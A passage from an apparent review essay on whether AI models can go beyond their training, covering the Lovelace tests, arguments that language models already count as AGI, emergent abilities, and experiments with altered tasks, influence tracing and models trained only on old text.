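When a user enters an input x, the model's output y depends on the parameters, the input and a second set of random numbers s, which the software uses to choose among likely tokens:

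y = F(θ, x, s) = F(T(A, D, r), x, s)

Hardware faults aside, everything a model does once its training is over follows from that training and its input. The objector adds that whatever follows from training and input cannot exceed training. If that were right, no model would ever exceed its training, so none would meet the beyond-training definition.

If a machine cannot exceed its training because what it does depends on its design, training and inputs, then people cannot exceed theirs either. What a person does depends on genes, upbringing, schooling, the situation at hand and perhaps some chance. By the same reasoning, Einstein did not exceed his education when he derived general relativity. Most definitions of AGI use people as the standard, so an argument that rules out this ability in people as well as machines cannot show that machines fall short of them.

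Samuel anticipated this, which is why he gave belief in magic and the belief that human will is an illusion as the only alternatives. Someone who believes that the human will stands outside ordinary causes can accept the argument for machines and reject it for people. But AGI then depends on whether a system has free will, which no result on an unfamiliar task could show. Chance would not provide such a will. If developers took the random numbers s from a radioactive source, nothing in the past would determine the output, but the model would be no better at anything.

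The added premise fails for two other reasons. A model's input is not part of its training, so a model that reads the rules of a newly invented game uses information its training did not supply. The premise also treats what follows from the training as if it were already in the training, which is the mistake Turing described.

The word "exceed" is tenable here only if it refers to a comparison. One possible comparison is between a machine's skill and that of its makers. Samuel's draughts program outperforms its maker, but so does a pocket calculator, so this comparison is not enough to define AGI.

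A more useful comparison is with a simpler method that uses the same training material. Suppose someone keeps a table of every position from the draughts program's past games, together with the move that led to a win. The table may do as well as the program in the positions it contains, but it gives no move in a new position. If the program still plays well there, it has gone beyond its recorded games. More generally, a system exceeds its training, relative to a chosen simpler method, on tasks where it succeeds and the simpler method fails.

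Whether a system exceeds its training depends on the method it is compared with. Even a spam filter does so when compared with a table of exact matches, but far fewer systems do when compared with a method that can find the most similar training examples and combine parts of them. People who disagree about language models often have different methods in mind. Once they agree on one, an experiment could support or refute the claim that a given system exceeds its training.

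### The Lovelace Test

Another response to the objection is to accept Lovelace's standard and test machines against it. The philosopher and computer scientist Selmer Bringsjord and two colleagues proposed such a test in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci, 2001). They complain that Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, encourages programmers to deliberately trick the judges. *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025) also connects their dissatisfaction with John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding the questions.

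In their test an artificial agent A, designed by a person H, passes if and only if it meets three conditions:

- A produces an output, o.
- A produced o by processes it can repeat, and not through a hardware fluke.
- H, or someone with H's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how A produced o.

The output can be anything, such as an idea, a novel or a piece of music, according to Vice. The condition that the process be repeatable excludes accidents. If a faulty memory chip made a printer produce a beautiful pattern, the designers might be unable to explain it, but the machine would deserve no credit. Samuel made the same exception for malfunctions.

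The test is hard to pass because H must be unable to explain the output, which is a stricter requirement than that the output surprise H. Turing's machines surprised him because he calculated carelessly, but he could find his mistake afterwards, so they would fail. The test also requires that nobody else with H's knowledge and resources could explain the output, so a machine can't pass merely because its designer is lazy or has forgotten how it works.

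This condition has drawn two opposite complaints. Mark Riedl's *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (2014) reports one of them, that no machine could ever pass because anyone able to build the machine could also explain its output, given enough time. This would apply even to a learning system, because its designers could work out what data it must have had to produce that output.

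The other complaint is that the Lovelace Test is far too easy to pass. Nobody can fully explain how a large neural network arrives at a particular sentence. Similarly, the developer of a spam filter with ten million parameters may have no idea why it marks one invoice as suspicious and another as harmless. If a system passes whenever its developer can't explain its output, the spam filter passes too.

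Both complaints can be right, because "explain" has two meanings. It can mean tracing the calculation that produced an output. Developers can do this for any network by repeating every multiplication, so every network fails the test. It can also mean giving an account that a person can follow of why the network produced that output and not another. Developers can seldom do this for large networks, so nearly all of them pass. Neither meaning separates systems with some originality from systems with none.

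The second meaning also shares the weakness of unexpected behaviour, because the spam filter would stop passing as soon as researchers worked out how it recognizes suspicious invoices. Even a small program can be hard to predict. Turing described one he had written that took a sixteen-digit number and replied with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict new ones. He knew the rule because he had written it, but nobody has that knowledge of a trained network.

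Bringsjord told Vice that engineers "know exactly what to expect" from their systems. But in *Thinking Machines?* (2020), an interview for Mind Matters, an outlet that argues for human exceptionalism, he conceded that learning systems are black boxes and that their makers could claim to satisfy one of his criteria. He said this does not matter when the task is simple. For example, people know what it is to keep a car in its lane, even if they do not know how a network learned to do it. He also dismissed AlphaGo's moves, however mysterious they look, because he considered Go "intrinsically easy": someone with enough time could in principle work out perfect play by exhaustive search.

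This reply avoids the problem of opaque networks, but it changes the test. The result now depends on whether people already have a method for the task, at least in principle, and no longer on whether the designers understand the machine. Bringsjord said the right sort of novel would impress him, once he had checked that nobody had stored any of it in the machine beforehand. He gave Flannery O'Connor's fiction as an example of writing for which no one has an algorithm. But a language model is an algorithm, found by training, that writes fiction. Its fiction may or may not be as good as O'Connor's, but none of the three conditions concerns quality.

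Bringsjord's standard is also higher than the beyond-training definition. His interviewer, Robert Marks, suggested that AlphaGo would be creative if it could play draughts without additional programming. Bringsjord called that mere problem-solving, since the two games have the same formal structure. He would rank it below putting something to a completely different use from the one it was made for, and even that would fall well short of "genuine origination". A system could therefore handle many tasks it was not trained for and still originate nothing in his sense. The AGI Society includes the Lovelace Test in its table of proposed tests for AGI, but the only entry there for GPT-6 Astra is "Prior GPT evidence".

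### Riedl's revision

Riedl's version, the Lovelace 2.0 Test, drops the condition about explanation. A human evaluator chooses a type of artifact, such as a story or a painting, and sets constraints on it in ordinary language. His example is a story in which a boy falls in love with a girl, aliens abduct him, and she saves the world with the help of a talking cat. The agent passes if the evaluator agrees that the result is a story and meets every constraint. A referee can veto demands that would be unrealistic for an average person. The result does not have to be beautiful or better than an unskilled person could manage.

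Riedl also proposed a score. Each evaluator sets one constraint in the first test, two in the second and so on, and stops at the agent's first failure. If evaluator i stops at test n_i, and there are |H| evaluators, the score is

Σ n_i / |H|

Riedl describes this as the average number of challenges passed, but the result is one too high because the agent did not pass test n_i. If three evaluators stop at tests 4, 6 and 8, the formula gives 6, but the agent passed 3, 5 and 7 tests, an average of 5. The error does not affect comparisons between agents, since every score is one too high. *Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021), a survey that calls the original test "rather abstract", repeats the formula and objects that the method takes a lot of human labour.

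The revision fixes the main fault of the original, because whether an agent passes no longer depends on how well its designers understand it. An opaque spam filter therefore has no advantage over a fully understood program. The agent can still surprise a sceptical evaluator, who can choose constraints that he or she expects it to fail. The constraints also make it hard to pass by storing answers, since there are about 8 trillion ways to choose five constraints from a list of only 1,000. Riedl claims that they make the test resistant to the Chinese Room argument as well, but this is doubtful. Searle allows the man in the room to give perfect answers, so harder questions do not affect his argument.

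The revision is a limited test of going beyond training, because Riedl's rules do not require the evaluator to choose a type of artifact that the training left out. This hardly mattered in 2014, when Riedl reported that no existing story generator could pass, mostly because people had to describe the world of the story to the program in advance. Today's language models need no such description, and developers now train them to write stories to order. A story about aliens and a talking cat may be a combination that no one has asked for before, but writing it is not a new kind of task for these models.

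## The argument that language models already do untrained tasks

When developers first trained networks to predict text, they were not setting out to build a storyteller or a translator. They got both anyway, and some people think this is enough to show that AGI already exists. The best-known version of the argument comes from Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, an essay that the magazine Noema published in 2023. Reduced to its steps, it says:

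1. Earlier AI systems did one task, or a fixed set of tasks, for which engineers had prepared them.
2. The leading language models perform competently even on novel tasks that nobody trained them to do.
3. This ability is what separates general intelligence from narrow intelligence.
4. Therefore AGI has arrived, flaws included.

In 2023 the flaws of language models included invented court cases and mistakes in simple arithmetic. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compare the models with ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable by later standards but that people could program for many purposes. They argue that fixing every flaw, including those people share, would mean building a superintelligence. Earlier that year, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues, made a similar claim about GPT-4. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the evidence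 for that claim was that GPT-4 could solve novel tasks in mathematics, coding, medicine and law.

The novelist and programmer Sloan (2026), in *AGI is here (and I feel fine)*, reaches the same conclusion from the plain meaning of "general". Every earlier landmark system did only what its makers trained it to do, whereas the range of things language models could do surprised even their developers. He dates AGI to 2020, when he says OpenAI's GPT-3 beat specialised models on a wide range of language tasks. He argues that if GPT-3's developers had seen the models of 2026 at the time, they would have immediately called them AGI.

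Sloan overrates GPT-3. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports that GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of what words mean in context when it was given a single example. His thought experiment is better evidence that people's expectations have risen since 2020 than that the models meet any particular definition of AGI.

### How a model picks up a task from its prompt

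Any skill that helps predict text lowers the training error, but sometimes only slightly. Suppose a model that cannot multiply gives the correct next token in a worked multiplication problem a probability of 0.01. If it learns to multiply and the probability rises to 0.9, the error at that position falls by ln(0.9/0.01), or about 4.5. If such a position occurs once in ten million tokens, the average error falls by 0.00000045.

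Musser reports that Agüera y Arcas now calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that mastering it makes a much broader capacity possible. The phrase echoes the computer science term "NP-complete". Mathematicians have proved that a fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for a whole class of problems. There is no comparable proof for language, only the method of describing a task in words and letting the model continue the text. The quality of the continuation depends on how well the model predicts rare and difficult text, which a low average error does not guarantee.

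Language and reasoning are separable in people. Brain damage can take away a person's ability to speak or understand words but leave the ability to do mathematics, play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that the two are not so cleanly separated in an LLM.

The recipe works because of in-context learning. Here is a prompt for an invented task:

2 apples, 5 pears → pears 7

9 plums, 3 figs → plums 12

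4 limes, 6 dates →

A capable model would probably continue with "dates 10", naming the more numerous fruit and adding the two amounts. When the model calculates the token after the last arrow, a part of the network called attention assigns a weight to each earlier token, so the model can use the two finished lines as well as the new one.

The examples do not fully determine the task, however. In both finished lines, the more numerous fruit is also the one that comes later in the alphabet. By that rule the answer would be "limes 10". An ideal predictor would weigh up every rule it could represent:

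P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(rule | examples) × P(answer | rule, new line)

Both rules fit the examples, so any preference between them must come from training, perhaps because people write about the larger of two amounts more often than about the alphabetical order of fruit. Adding the line "1 quince, 8 cherries → cherries 9" would eliminate the alphabetical rule. A real network only approximates this sum, but there too the prompt selects and combines things the model can already represent.

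Agüera y Arcas and Norvig see in-context learning as the main advance, because it extends a model's range from the tasks in its training text to any task a person can describe. People can set a model any such task, but how well it performs depends on whether its training supplied suitable component skills.

### Whether the tasks were new

The essay's own example of a novel task is listing "equiantonyms", which it defines as pairs of opposites with the same number of letters, such as "east" and "west". It does not report how well any model did. Text on the internet contains plenty of opposites and plenty of word puzzles, so only the combination is new. The example has also lost some of its value since 2023, because the essay itself may now be in models' training data.

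Another of their examples is easier to check. They write that large models can translate between two languages even when the training data contains no translations between them. A model might have been trained on Icelandic-English and English-Tamil translations, but no Icelandic-Tamil ones. If developers searched the data and found none, successful Icelandic-Tamil translation would show that the model had combined what it learned separately, although translation as a kind of task would still have been in the data.

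In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, 2023), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis object that outsiders do not know what the models were trained on. GPT-4's exam results are hard to interpret, for instance, because outsiders do not know how many law exams were in its training data. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig partly agree. They write that developers often tune a model narrowly to the question types in an exam, and that today's models are not qualified lawyers or doctors even when they pass.

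Wei and colleagues describe more controlled evidence, in which developers fine-tuned models on many tasks phrased as instructions, then gave them instructions for a task outside that set. In one such study, the fine-tuning made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer perform worse and helped only much larger ones. This shows that the larger models could transfer instruction-following to a task missing from the fine-tuning, though the task may still have appeared in the web text used for pre-training.

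Researchers often say that nobody "explicitly" trained a model for a task. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) finds this usage in studies of numerical understanding, analogy and legal reasoning. If "explicitly" means that nobody set the task and scored the answers during training, the claim that models do untrained tasks was largely true in 2020 and has become less true as developers fine-tune models on more kinds of work. If it means that the training text contained no examples of the task, the claim is mostly unproven for models whose training data is secret, and testing it requires experiments that control the training data.

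### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

For a time, the way new abilities appeared seemed to support the argument. Wei and colleagues collected dozens of cases in which larger models had an ability that small ones lacked, and called such abilities emergent. On a test of short sums, mostly with three-digit numbers, versions of GPT-3 trained with fewer than about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations scored close to zero. Above that scale, scores began to climb steeply. Nobody could have predicted this by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

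Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), answered that the jumps came from the choice of metric. Suppose a test accepts a five-digit answer only if every digit is right, and a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. Its score is p⁵, so as p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. If the test gave partial credit for each digit, the improvement would look gradual.

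Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. On six of their tasks, the probability that small models gave to correct answers was already rising while their accuracy stayed near chance. But they considered the explanation incomplete, because jumps also occurred in classification tasks, where a model does not have to get a long string exactly right. Quanta Magazine also reported that some scientists thought Schaeffer's result did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

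Later work suggests that some jumps are real but depend partly on chance. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes training many models on addition, with different random starting values, and testing them on longer sums. At many model sizes, the results fell into two clusters, one good and one poor. A researcher who trained one model of each size could therefore find a smooth curve or a sudden leap, depending on the random starting values. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports experiments on models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random starts for each size. Abilities appeared abruptly during training, when a model learned the attention patterns the task depended on.

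The average scores used for forecasting can still be fairly smooth. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used about 7,000 saved versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the scores a developer can hope to reach with a given amount of pre-training. It estimated a score of 54% on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark with 10²⁴ operations. Some of the smoothness comes from the method, however, because the study fitted an S-shaped curve. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable leaps in capability are.

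Whether a model improves suddenly at a task has little to do with whether it was trained on that task. A model might suddenly learn addition after reading thousands of worked sums, or gradually improve at something its data never contained. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig do not rely on sudden jumps. They accept Schaeffer's result and conclude that general intelligence is continuous, but they also describe a "meaningful discontinuity" between narrow and general systems. These two statements are compatible only if the discontinuity is in the range of tasks a system will attempt, while its performance on them varies continuously.

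Krakauer and colleagues call an ability emergent only if a new, simpler representation inside the network accounts for the success. They also distinguish capability from intelligence. A calculator contains many efficient procedures but cannot draw analogies between them, whereas a mathematician explains more and more with a few basic ideas. A language model could pass thousands of tests in the calculator's way or the mathematician's. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proposes checking by intervening in the network, for example by disabling part of it to see whether the ability disappears.

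### Competence without reliability

Marcus and Davis also accuse Agüera y Arcas and Norvig of lowering the standard for AGI. They point out that the models of 2023 could not reliably multiply five-digit numbers or follow the rules of chess, although their training text presumably explained both. To them, a system that fails at what it has read about is a poor candidate for general intelligence. They add that a technology can be useful for many things without being intelligent. Nobody calls graphics chips AGI, for example, although engineers developed them for video games and later used them to train neural networks.

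People had to write new software for each new use of the graphics chip, while a language model needs only a description of the task, so the parallel is not close. The point about reliability is harder to answer, even though systems have improved greatly since 2023. If a job has 20 steps and a model gets each step right 90% of the time, with no chance to correct itself, it finishes the job correctly about 12% of the time. "Performs competently" could refer to the model's success rate on each step or on the whole job.

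Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would say that a slow or error-prone general system is still general, as ENIAC was. That is reasonable for a system that is somewhat worse than people at all kinds of tasks. It is less convincing if the model makes many more errors as tasks become less familiar, because then it is competent mainly where its training prepared it. An average score over familiar and unfamiliar tasks would hide this. To support the claim that a model performs competently on novel tasks, testers would have to report its success rate on those tasks separately and compare it with the success rate of people who were equally new to them.

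### The *Nature* comment and its replies

In February 2026, *Nature* published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who argue that current LLMs already have human-level general intelligence. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes three tiers of evidence. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation, for which she mentions a 2025 experiment where judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time. The middle, expert tier includes gold-medal performance in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The top tier is revolutionary discovery, which few people ever achieve. Chen and his colleagues hold that LLMs meet the lower two tiers, and that nobody requires more of a person before considering them generally intelligent.

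They do not require a system to be perfect, to master everything or to work as a human mind does. They do not require autonomy either. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* includes a passage in which they compare LLMs to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered accurately but only when asked. So even if they are right, their argument supports only the clause about tasks in the beyond-training definition, not the clause about decisions.

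*Nature* printed at least two replies. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, is a longer version of one. They argue that high scores on benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, are weak evidence because developers increasingly train on the tests or on very similar data. They also cite a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including photographs they hadn't seen before. The pigeons had shown what Chollet calls local generalization, and nobody concluded that they could reason flexibly about other things.

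Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that behaviour alone cannot establish intelligence, because quite different processes can produce the same behaviour. Yet their most useful evidence is about behaviour. In a comparison of how people and models rate the reliability of news sources, the final ratings often agreed, but when evidence was sparse or mixed, people tended to withhold judgement while the models gave confident verdicts. Testers could look for that difference without knowing the underlying process.

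In *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) argues that engineers know LLMs work by statistically predicting tokens, and that this explains their behaviour without any need to suppose intelligence. To establish AGI, he says, someone would have to show behaviour that this mechanism could not fully explain. No machine that works as designed could ever meet this demand, which resembles the argument that no machine can exceed its training. If neuroscientists one day explained the brain as completely, Vannacci could still call people intelligent, because he takes the concept of intelligence from them. But he could no longer give the lack of another explanation as a reason.

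In the comments at Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin gave a sharper reason not to rely on outputs. A large enough look-up table could hold a good reply to every possible typed input, and nobody would call the table intelligent. He grants that the table might have to be larger than the visible universe. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, similarly criticises the comment for assuming functionalism, the theory that what matters about a mind is what it does.

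The table is a problem for Chen and his colleagues but not for the beyond-training definition. Its makers would have prepared every reply in advance, so no input would take it beyond what they had put in. A language model that gave the same replies would have produced most of them without a stored answer. But testers could not tell the two apart from their replies. They would need to know how each system was built, so applying the beyond-training definition requires some evidence besides a system's behaviour.

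### Learning from less, and originality

Chen and his colleagues also answer the complaint that LLMs need far more data than children do. They say that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays just as well as one who took a single year. Bach thinks the amount of data matters. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be "much more compact than us" and would learn and reason much better after far less reading.

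The chess comparison works for skills a system already has, but not for learning new ones, because a player who needs ten years to learn each game will do badly at a new one. However, a model might need an enormous amount of text once and then learn new tasks from a few lines of a prompt. In that case, we could infer little about its ability to go beyond its training from the amount of text it was first trained on. Bach's requirement is therefore stricter than the beyond-training definition unless slow learning persists after training, which would have to be tested separately.

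Goertzel told Musser that OpenAI's Astra lacks a creative spark and does only what he could do himself, but faster. Goertzel has spent decades in AI research, so matching him in many areas of his work would be a high standard for generality. Most people do not regularly produce ideas that an expert could not have had, so if AGI requires such ideas, many people lack general intelligence. His complaint about originality is more relevant to superintelligence, or to the kind of origination Bringsjord wanted to test for.

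### Jagged AGI

The most lasting objection is that the models' abilities are so uneven. In November 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, wrote in his newsletter One Useful Thing that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was "almost" AGI, or what he calls "Jagged AGI". He defines AGI as a system that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks possible on a computer. This definition leaves out physical work, dealing with people and most whole jobs.

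One of Mollick's trials is a good candidate for an untrained task. He asked the model to turn a small keyboard with light-up keys and a knob into a games console, and he could find no public instructions for doing this. From that one prompt, the model read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to set the lights and read the knob, and wrote six games. The job was probably new, but it combined the familiar tasks of reading code and writing games, and Mollick notes that developers have concentrated on coding.

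Mollick's other results were more mixed. The model designed a study of company registration fees, found the data and wrote a paper that estimated a 17% rise in new companies after Colorado cut its fee from $50 to $1. He thought the paper was close to a real contribution, but it ran to 182 pages because the model added an analysis for every criticism and never cut anything. He also asked for a website that would make a famously hard literature course from 1941 fun, and the first version was accurate but joyless. The model could fix such problems in minutes once he pointed them out, but it did not notice them by itself. These are one user's impressions of tasks he chose himself, and no human experts did the same tasks for comparison.

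Whether unevenness counts against AGI depends partly on how people combine the scores. Suppose one system scores 70 out of 100 on each of ten kinds of task, while another scores 100 on seven of them and 0 on three. Both average 70. The second is better than the first at most tasks, as Mollick's wording requires, but nobody could safely give it a task without knowing which kind it was. Sloan similarly distinguishes the models' "immediate generality" from the "eventual generality" of a diligent person, who may start badly but keeps working until the problem is solved. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) rejects the idea of a single scale from less to more intelligent. It defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, and holds that a system can have this ability while making mistakes that few people would make.

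For the beyond-training definition, the more important question is where a model's gaps are. If the model is strong wherever developers have trained it heavily and weak elsewhere, its breadth mostly reflects how much they trained it on. If its strengths and weaknesses have little to do with its training, it may be general in an unfamiliar way. The keyboard games worked on the first attempt and the literature course did not, which fits the first explanation. But developers have not published what Fable's training covered, so a few trials like these cannot rule out the second.

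## Experiments on tasks unlike the training data

Mollick could not tell whether Fable's gaps follow its training, because he did not know what the training covered. Researchers get around this problem by changing a rule in a familiar task, training a model on text they control, tracing an answer to the training documents that made it likely, or setting problems that nobody has solved. Each method rules out some of the ways training could have supplied an answer.

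### Altered versions of familiar tasks

A model that has learned a general procedure should still get the right answer when one rule changes. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 11 tasks. One was adding two-digit numbers in base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8 and carries at nine instead of ten. In 35 + 48, for example, 5 + 8 makes one nine with four left over, so one writes 4 and carries 1. The answer is 84, compared with 83 in base 10. Anyone who understands carrying can do both sums the same way.

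Wu and colleagues write a task as f_w(x), where x is the input and w is the set of rules. An ordinary test gives the model a new x under the usual rules, while theirs keeps the task and changes w. If the task is about equally hard under both sets of rules, a lower score under the unusual rules means part of the model's skill depends on the usual ones.

A model could also fail because it never took in the instruction. To check for this, Wu and colleagues asked an easier question under the same rules, such as which number follows 8 in base 9. A model that answers "10" and gets the sums wrong has taken in the rule but can't apply it in a longer calculation.

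In other tasks with similar changes, models had to run programs in a version of Python that numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0, judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, find chords on a retuned guitar, and write code that draws a house upside down. The early 2023 versions of GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 generally did worse under the altered rules, though they still beat chance on most tasks. In arithmetic, some scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. GPT-4 usually passed the easier check of whether it understood the altered rules, so misunderstanding them does not explain most of its losses.

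The models did much better when a rule was common. All four added more accurately in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10 but rare. Among the altered guitar tunings, GPT-4 did best on drop-D, which many players use. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples in the prompt narrowed the gap in arithmetic but did not close it, and the last few examples helped little.

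The gap could overstate the models' weakness, because some altered tasks are harder than the originals. Base 11 needs an extra digit. A musician asked for the seventh note of a tune in an unusual key may have to recall the note in the usual key and then transpose it. People might also do worse under new rules, at least when hurried. Wu and colleagues expect that people would manage with enough time, but they did not test any people. The gap could also understate the weakness, since the web contains some base-9 arithmetic and some upside-down drawings. Models that did better under the usual rules mostly did better under the altered ones too, so part of their skill carried over.

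*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) made smaller changes to school word problems, turning them into templates and filling in new names and numbers. Scores varied from one version to the next and fell when the numbers changed. Adding a clause that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer, such as a remark that some of the fruit was small, lowered scores by as much as 65%. Such remarks also mislead schoolchildren, so this is weaker evidence of memorization than a drop caused by new numbers alone.

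Both studies tested models that developers have long since replaced. A 2026 model can also write a short program that adds in any base. It would get the sums right, but correct sums would not show whether it could do the carrying without the program.

A more recent experiment tested a model with and without the names that reveal a question's subject. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes giving an open model with 20 billion parameters pairs of rival explanations, such as relativity and Lorentz's theory of the aether, and asking which was the reinterpretation. The model was right in 87% of 60 trials with the real names, but in only 48% when the experimenters replaced every name with an arbitrary label. Guessing would give 50%. The model still chose correctly every time on relativity, because the expression (1 − v²)^(−1/2) is recognizable from its algebra.

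Some of the loss in accuracy probably came from removing words that carry meaning, rather than from the model failing to recall histories it had read. A physicist would also struggle with a theory in which every quantity had a random name. Two of the five cases were controls that the experimenters had constructed, so the model is unlikely to have read about them, yet accuracy on those also fell, from 83% to 25%.

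### Small models with known training data

Altering a task makes it rarer in the training data, but only someone who controls all of that data can be sure the task is absent. Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained small language models from scratch on artificial tasks that transform strings of letters. One operation replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so GOLF becomes TBYS. Another rotates the letters, so GOLF becomes OLFG. Applying both gives BYST. The models learned to write out the intermediate string before the answer, a practice called chain of thought, which many people take as a sign that a model is reasoning.

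The experimenters then varied one thing at a time, testing combinations of operations left out of training, strings and chains of a different length, and prompts in a different format. The models were nearly perfect on cases like those in training, but their accuracy collapsed on new combinations. They often wrote fluent steps that led to a wrong answer. Fine-tuning on a few examples of the new kind quickly restored accuracy, which suggests that the models had learned to handle one more kind of case without acquiring a general method. Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain of thought is brittle outside the training distribution.

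It is doubtful whether this applies to large models. A network trained on only two operations on letters has had little opportunity to learn that operations in general can be combined, whereas a commercial model has been trained on millions of examples of people combining procedures, in recipes, proofs and software. Size can also change the result, as in Wei and colleagues' instruction-tuning experiment, where transfer to a new task appeared only in much larger models. The letter experiments therefore show that writing out steps is not enough by itself to take a model beyond its training, but not that a model with far more varied training would fail in the same way.

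### Tracing an answer to its documents

With a large model, researchers can sometimes work backwards from an answer to the text that made it likely. Deleting one document and training the whole model again would show that document's effect, but the cost makes this impossible for millions of documents. Influence functions estimate the effect instead. In simplified form, the influence of document d on an answer q is

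I(d, q) ≈ g_qᵀ H⁻¹ g_d

Here g_q is the change in the parameters that would most increase the probability of the answer, and g_d is the change that training on the document produces. H describes how sharply the training error curves in each direction, so H⁻¹ gives more weight to directions in which it curves less. A large positive result means training on the document made the answer more likely.

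In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis and colleagues (2024) studied two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and looked for the documents that most influenced their answers among 2.5 billion tokens of their pre-training data. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and they were mostly different for each question. For simple mathematical reasoning, the most influential documents usually contained neither the answer nor the results of the intermediate steps. The same documents tended to influence many questions of the same type, and they often demonstrated a method, for example with a formula or code.

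This is good evidence against the idea that models answer such questions by looking up stored results. A model that has read how to calculate the slope of a line, and then does it for two new points, is applying a learned procedure. However, the procedure was in the training text, so finding the slope was not a new kind of task. The estimates are also approximate, and the documents were a small sample of what the models had read, so the rest could have included a page with the exact answer.

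Another way to trace an answer is to search the training data for its words. OLMoTrace, a tool that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, finds passages in a model's output that match its training text word for word. It works because the institute publishes the training data of its OLMo models. The tool can find a copied sentence quickly, but it misses an argument that the model reproduces in different words.

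### Models trained only on old text

Training a system only on data from before a certain date excludes an idea in every wording, provided nobody had the idea before then. Hassabis proposed a test of this kind, with a 1911 cut-off, at a summit in early 2026. The News International's *New AGI benchmark* (2026) quotes him as saying that if a system trained this way produced general relativity, "it's AGI". *The Einstein Test* (2025) had already proposed a cut-off before 1905, the year of special relativity, with a committee to review the training and make sure that no prompt hints at the answer. Although the two tests are nearly identical, *The Einstein Test* treats success as a sign of a candidate for superintelligence rather than of AGI.

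Most physicists alive in 1911 would have failed Hassabis's test, so a system's failure would be weak evidence that it lacks human-level general intelligence. A system trained on everything up to 1911 would also have Einstein's starting point for general relativity, though not the geometry and equations he added later. In 1907 he published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, and in 1911 he calculated that gravity would bend light.

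*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) argues that language models could not have come up with general relativity. Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, distinguishes induction, which finds patterns in data, and deduction, which works out consequences, from abduction, which proposes a new explanation. In his view, language models have mastered induction and are quickly improving at deduction, but have no mechanism for abduction. He uses general relativity as his example because so little observational data suggested it. If creativity means finding a compact description of data, there has to be enough data to make a new description worthwhile. The best-known anomaly in Newton's theory was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which a model could just as well store as an exception. The argument does not rule out a system that looks for conflicts between theories instead of patterns in measurements, and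 a conflict between Newtonian gravity and special relativity was already visible in 1907.

Several groups have trained models on old text. Talkie, with 13 billion parameters, was the largest its makers knew of in April 2026. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court cases (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). They also built a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computation, but trained it on the web.

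In their most relevant experiment, Levine and colleagues tested whether models trained on pre-1931 text could learn to program. That text predates both electronic digital computers and Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. They gave the models a few Python functions as examples, followed by a problem from a standard programming test, and counted the problem as solved if any of 100 attempts was correct. The models did far worse than those trained on the web, but their results improved slowly with model size.

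Every correct program was either a single simple line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to an example in the prompt. For the best one, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and the model had to write the decoder. It copied the encoder and changed the plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but the model had 100 attempts, and a model that merely copies the encoder needs only one lucky change to get the decoder. A model that gets a problem right on only 2% of attempts has about an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100.

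Even so, Python was more clearly a new kind of task for these models than most test tasks are for commercial models. The old text contained ciphers, algebra and perhaps instructions for calculating machines, but no Python. The models had modest success, which came from learning from the prompt.

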